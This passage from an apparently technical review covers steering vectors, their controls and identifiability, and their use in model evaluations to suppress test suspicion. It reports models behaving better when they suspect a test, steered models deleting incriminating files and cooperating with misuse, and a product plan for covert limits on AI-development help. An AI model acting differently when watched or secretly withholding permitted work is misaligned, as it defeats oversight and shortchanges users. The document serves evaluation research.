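Testing whether steering one concept changes others requires text labelled for several concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and controlled how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training data.

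The features looked well separated by the usual correlational measures. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The team then set the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as positive sentiment, to five times its highest natural value and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. The intended value rose, but unrelated ones often changed too.

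Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. These are the averages when the training data had a low correlation (0.1) between concepts:

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Each unwanted effect can be smaller than the intended one even when the score is below 1, because the score compares the intended effect with the sum of seven to nine unwanted ones. For the TopK SAE on Gemma, the unwanted effects together were about 2.2 times as large as the intended one, so they averaged roughly a quarter to a third of its size, which is still substantial. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder has the strongest identifiability theorem of the three, but it was not the most selective on average.

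Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can therefore act without interfering and still both be unselective. For example, if one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises each by 1, steering with both can raise sentiment by exactly 3 and tense by exactly 2, even though each feature changes both concepts.

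A researcher with labels for both concepts may be able to correct additive side effects by combining the features so that the unwanted effects cancel, as in the earlier mixture of formality and length. The team didn't try this, and their additivity test used only positive strengths. They also measured concepts with probes instead of reading generated text, so the size of the side effects in actual replies is uncertain.

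### Judges, strengths and controls

Most scores for free-form text come from a judge model, which can make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that clearly contained the intended topic but got a concept score of 0. In a small trial, students tended to give some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Judges can also refuse to score a reply. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) switched judges because one judge's content filter blocked 66% of the sets of texts for AxBench concepts in a development run. If replies with a strong steering effect are more likely to be blocked, leaving them out biases the average.

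Word lists, such as those Venkatesh and Kurapath used, avoid refusals, but text can match them by accident. A vector that makes the model repeat "therefore" could raise a formality score without making the text more formal. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, because they compare only two tokens. If steering lowers one logit by 5 and the other by 6, the score rises by 1, even though both answers may have become less likely.

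Choosing the steering strength on the test data inflates the result. Suppose a vector has no effect, a researcher tries 14 strengths, and each average score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best of the 14 will look about 0.17 better than no steering. AxBench avoids this by choosing the strength on five instructions and testing it on five others. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) separates the data less strictly, since the three concepts it uses to choose settings partly overlap with its 500 test concepts. The bias is probably small because so few concepts overlap.

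Steering strength also affects text quality. In AxBench, stronger steering always made replies follow the instruction less well. Bas and Novak found that as strength increased, the intended trait usually became stronger and then weaker. A fair comparison of methods therefore shows both the behaviour and the text quality at several strengths, or compares the methods at equal quality.

Many experiments don't include random directions, and AxBench reports no score for them. Jørgensen and Hansen's "random" baseline consists of randomly chosen SAE features, each tested on its own published label. It therefore measures the quality of typical labels, not the effect of an arbitrary vector. In a proper control, many random vectors of the same length as the steering vector are added at the same layer and positions, with their strength chosen by the same procedure. A steering vector that was no better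 than a random one would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 of them.

Random vectors are an easy standard, however, because models tend to respond more strongly to directions along which natural activations vary. Two harder controls use such directions:

- **Vectors for other concepts.** These test whether any meaningful direction would do. In Shih and colleagues' past-tense experiment, a vector for another task did better than the intended one.
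- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher reverses a random half of the training differences before averaging, then rescales the result to the length of the real vector. This keeps the kinds of variation in the training data but removes the consistent difference between the two sides.

The judge also needs a control. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* tests a method that produces texts to explain a vector, and a judge then picks the matching concept from a list. When the researchers substituted texts made for a different vector, the judge picked that other vector's concept in 97% of AxBench text cases, so it was responding to the texts rather than guessing the expected answer.

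Passing all these controls would show that the effect depends on the direction, but not that the direction is unique, because vectors from other prompt types might pass them too.

### Failures that better identification could fix

Some failures happen because the researcher has the wrong vector. A vector that also captures a letter, a writing style or text length could improve with better-matched training pairs, and one that mixes in unwanted concepts could improve with labels for each concept. Choosing different features from the same SAE nearly tripled its AxBench score, so the earlier score was partly due to choosing the wrong features. More data of the same kind would probably help less. In Braun's experiments, vectors from 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500 pairs, but steering still moved many inputs the wrong way.

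Even with perfect identification, steering can fail because a single vector may not suit every input. Suppose adding a small vector v changes the score on input i by gᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the gradient of the score. If two inputs have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any vector that raises one score lowers the other. But a vector can raise both scores even when the gradients have a negative cosine. For example, the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, yet the vector (1, 0) raises both scores by 1. By Gordan's theorem, a vector that raises every score exists unless some combination of the gradients, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero.

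This condition is too easy to meet on a small test set. In 4,096 dimensions, the gradients for 500 inputs will usually be linearly independent, and then some vector raises all 500 scores. That vector may work only on those inputs, so a researcher has to test it on new ones.

The circle of weekdays is a known case where no constant vector can work. For many behaviours, we still don't know why steering fails. Steering worked poorly on the same datasets with all seven prompt types, which Braun takes as a sign that the model doesn't represent those behaviours along one direction. But Tan and colleagues found that steerability was also similar in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. A dataset that mixes several behaviours under one name, or contains ambiguous questions, would produce the same pattern in both models.

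To help separate these explanations, a researcher could train the best fixed vector, the best fixed direction whose strength depends on the input, and an edit whose direction also depends on the input, then test all three on new prompts. If the fixed vector removed most of the errors, the original vector was the problem. If only the third edit did so, the behaviour probably has no single steering direction in that model.

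## What alignment uses of steering require

How much these errors matter depends on what the steering is for. A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot can use any vector that reduces sycophancy without making its other answers worse. A researcher who wants to know why the chatbot was sycophantic has to be more careful, because another vector with the same effect might suggest a different cause.

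| Use | What has to be true | Does the vector have to be unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | The edit has the intended effect on new inputs and few side effects | No, any vector that does this will do |
| Explaining behaviour | The edit changes the variable that the model itself uses | Yes, if rival vectors would give different explanations |
| Predicting how a model would act if it didn't suspect a test | The edit removes the suspicion and leaves alone everything else that affects the behaviour | Not necessarily, but all vectors that qualify must give the same prediction |

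Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used steering for this kind of prediction when testing new models. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make its results a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. For this reason, the company left out full results from one set of misalignment tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. For several other models, it tried to remove the suspicion by steering.

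### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never acted unethically, but in more than 80% of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

To find out whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active over training on misalignment tests. The remaining four vectors were each the difference in activations between two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

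All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but with some of them it still took no misaligned actions. Most of the others led to misaligned actions at rates of 1% to 5%, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. Ten random SAE features reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, had a rate of about 11% without steering.

The random features show that steering with an arbitrary vector doesn't always make the model misbehave, but they are a fair control only for the ten chosen features, which had the same length. The team didn't rescale the four prompt-based vectors to that length. The sample is also small. A vector with a true rate of 3% would produce no misaligned actions on 100 prompts about 5% of the time, so results of 0% and 2% hardly differ. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the gap between 0% and 9%, though picking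 the highest of 14 results exaggerates that gap.

The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on suspecting a test, but that this doesn't explain all of its improvement over earlier models. It adds that the model isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, since noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

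Steering alone can't show that these features affect the model's behaviour when nobody is steering. The team therefore sampled 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model and examined those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted which of these replies were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features affect the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

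### Two vectors, two conclusions

Two vectors can be equally good at suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested and still support opposite conclusions about whether it would misbehave without that suspicion. Suppose vector v removes only the suspicion, while vector w also removes the model's caution. Either vector would make Model A misbehave if only suspicion prevents it from doing so, but only w would make Model B misbehave if caution is the only thing preventing it.

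| Edit | Replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, Model A | Misaligned actions, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Steering against v | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Steering against w | 10% | 9% | 9% |

A researcher who steers Model B with w would wrongly conclude that the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Steering with v would lead to the correct conclusion that suspicion makes no difference to its behavior. Both vectors reduce mentions of tests by the same amount, so the researcher can't use that reduction to tell which vector to trust.

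Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might bundle suspicion with ethical behaviour in this way, but considers this unlikely because the prompts behind the vectors don't mention good or bad conduct. A vector can still carry something else that affects conduct. One of the four prompt-based vectors contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI "having a conversation with a user". When the team steered towards the second description, the model deleted incriminating files in a scenario that had no human user. Its reply began "I'd be happy to help with the overnight processing tasks!", so the edit may have made the model more eager to please as well as less suspicious. Anthropic suggests that the edit may instead have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or damaged its reasoning.

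### Later Claude models

Similar experiments appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. These are the results from automated audits, in which another model sets up scenarios and tries to bring out bad behaviour:

| Model | Vectors | Controls | Change in misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
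| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Prompt contrasts and SAE features | Random SAE features | Modest rise, with a weaker rise for the controls |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Four prompt contrasts | Unrelated prompt contrasts | Moderate rise for one vector, much smaller effects for the others and the controls |
| Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | Three new prompt contrasts | Unrelated prompt contrasts | Moderate rise for all three, small or no effects for the controls |

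An unrelated contrast might be the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". For steering vectors built from prompts, this is a better control than a random SAE feature because researchers construct the control and the steering vector in the same way.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributes part of the rise to steering itself, which pushes activations outside their usual range. In separate tests of deception and sycophancy, some of the chosen vectors improved the model's behaviour, but random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much. Anthropic infers that suspicion of being tested affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it had changed both the vectors and the tests, and the weaker effect could also mean that the new vectors captured the suspicion less well.

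In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua points out that the team steered Opus 4.5 at only one layer and that the model still sometimes mentioned tests. He would have more confidence in the result if steering at several layers eliminated those mentions. A commenter replied that this might prove little, because steering could instead suppress the model's willingness to say controversial things or its awareness of what influences its decisions. Hua expected the model's stated and unstated suspicions of being tested to decrease together, at least with vectors built from contrasting prompts.

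Anthropic's later test on Opus 4.6 gives each of them some support. Steering at all layers almost eliminated mentions of tests in a blackmail scenario. The team looked for unspoken suspicion with an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. By this measure, suspicion fell substantially but remained fairly common. If the descriptions are accurate, the steered results don't show how Opus 4.6 would act without suspicion, because it was often still suspicious. But the team sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if even one description mentioned an evaluation. If each description had an independent 2% chance of mentioning one by mistake, about 64% of transcripts would be counted even if Opus 4.6 was never suspicious.

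The contrast between testing and conversation was again the only vector with a clear effect on Opus 4.6. It mainly made the model more cooperative with misuse and with harmful system prompts, as greater eagerness to help would also do. Anthropic offers two other explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic settings than its test results suggest. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in ordinary use. If the second explanation is correct, steering removes something the model would normally have, and the unsteered result better predicts its ordinary behaviour.

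Cooperation with misuse also rose most in Mythos Preview, although none of its three vectors came from a contrast with conversation, so eagerness to help a user is less likely to be the whole explanation. But one vector came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. Those prompts are partly about conduct, so the argument Anthropic used against bundling in Sonnet 4.5 is weaker here. Deception scores also rose slightly, but Anthropic attributes this to marginal changes in ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

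Suspicion is also hard to measure. For Mythos Preview, the team built a probe from prompts with and without statements such as "this is a test", and compared it with verbal descriptions of the model's activations. The two were only weakly correlated, so at least one measured suspicion poorly. The model showed suspicion in 7.6% of its turns in the audits, judging by the verbal descriptions and its own words, and most of it was unspoken. In a sample of internal coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%.

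When Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) uses verbal descriptions of activations, instead of steering, to look for the model's unstated motives. In some of the transcripts that the company had flagged as concerning, the model seemed to believe it was being tested in a fake environment, but misbehaved anyway. Suspicion might even encourage misbehaviour if the model thinks nothing real is at stake. Suppose suspicion prevents misbehaviour on 5 of 100 prompts and causes it on another 5. Removing the suspicion would change the model's behaviour on ten prompts but leave the overall rate of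 misbehaviour at 5%. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the results prompt by prompt.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) uses the same vector for three purposes, each relying on a different assumption. The method starts from a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for replies that show the trait and those for replies that don't.

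**Monitoring.** The team predicted how strongly the model's next reply would show a trait by measuring how far activations pointed along that trait's vector. The predictions worked mainly by separating prompts that encouraged the trait from prompts that discouraged it, and were less accurate among prompts of the same type. The team also measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model along each vector. These shifts correlated with changes in the matching trait at 0.76 to 0.97, but they also correlated with changes in other traits at 0.34 to 0.86. A high reading for one trait may therefore partly reflect another.

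Even a perfect steering vector can be a poor monitor. Suppose adding (1, 1) to an activation makes a model one unit more evil and changes nothing else, while adding (0, 1) makes it one unit more formal. If we monitor for evil by taking the activation's dot product with (1, 1), the reading rises by 2 for each unit of evil and by 1 for each unit of formality. A reply that is two units more formal would then get the same reading as one that is one unit more evil. Monitoring with (1, 0) would avoid this, because formality doesn't change that dot product.

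**Steering at inference.** Subtracting the vector while the model writes reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. This use requires only that the edit be reliable and specific, so any other vector with the same effects would work as well.

**Steering during training.** Some fine-tuning data make a model more evil or sycophantic as a side effect. Chen and colleagues added the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. The method limited the growth of the trait and preserved general ability better than steering at inference did. It assumes that the vector has the same effect as the change that training would otherwise make.

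Suppose a developer adds a steering vector during training and removes it afterward. Suppose also that fitting the data requires the trait score to rise by 3, that training fits the data exactly, and that effects add. If the vector raises the score by 3, the weights don't need to change, and removing the vector returns the score to its original value. But if the vector also makes replies one unit longer, which the data don't require, training will teach the model to write replies one unit shorter, and this change will remain after the developer removes the vector. Two vectors that are equivalent at the start can also come to have different effects during training, because the later layers change.

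### Control without a unique direction

There is good evidence that control doesn't require a unique direction. Whole cones of directions can control refusal, and SAE features steer well when chosen only for their effect on the output. Where Tan and colleagues' vectors had worked well, they mostly kept working under new instructions.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a planned use of steering in a commercial product. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would secretly limit its help with frontier AI development, using methods that included steering vectors. After strong criticism, the company abandoned the hidden limits within 48 hours. Steering for this purpose must leave legitimate requests unaffected, especially since users who got worse answers wouldn't know why, but it doesn't require knowing how the model represents AI development.

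Researchers who judge steering by its results can also point to Sonnet 4.5. The model took no misaligned actions in the ordinary test, but steering showed that it could. This was a useful warning whether or not any of the 14 vectors was the model's own representation of suspicion. But the highest rate under steering, 8% to 9%, doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Mishra and colleagues cite the 8% result and argue more generally that what a model does under steering doesn't show what users could get it to do with prompts.

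Hua and his collaborators tested steering on models whose deployment behaviour they already knew. They trained the models to act differently in tests and in deployment, then steered them into their deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise trigger the test behaviour. They could therefore tell that the steering worked without knowing whether the vector was unique. This is better evidence for using steering to predict behaviour than a drop in how often a model mentions being tested. However, a model that has learned two distinct modes of behaviour may separate them more cleanly than Claude does.

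The opposing argument is that success in one setting may not carry over to another. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, which takes persona vectors as its main example, argues that non-unique vectors may rely on fragile correlations that could fail on new kinds of input, after a model update or under adversarial prompting. There is experimental evidence for failure on new kinds of input. Gao and colleagues' vectors failed on one dataset when the answer letters changed, and Venkatesh and Kurapath's supposedly equivalent vectors differed more on new topics and genres.

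The system cards suggest that steering results may not carry over to new models. The contrast between fictional and real scenarios was one of the two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.5's audits, but it had little effect in Opus 4.6's. The method may have failed to capture suspicion in the newer model, or the newer model's behaviour may depend less on suspicion. The teams also used different layers and strengths, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Identifying the right direction in Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't have shown this either, because training a new model can change both the direction and its effects.

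Researchers could predict behaviour without a unique vector by collecting many vectors that reduce suspicion by the same amount on several measures, then checking whether steering with each produces similar rates of misaligned behaviour. If the rates are similar, it matters less which vector is correct. In Sonnet 4.5, the rates ranged from 0% to 9% across vectors, but Anthropic hadn't matched the vectors for how much suspicion they removed.

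Vectors that share a flaw could all give the same wrong answer, so the collection should include vectors from different kinds of data. Another commenter on Hua's posts suggested turning real user requests into very similar artificial tests, so that the two requests in each pair would differ in little besides whether they were real. Hua thought this reasonable but guessed that current open-weight models couldn't tell such requests apart. If a model can't, the average difference in its activations between them won't contain a representation of being tested.
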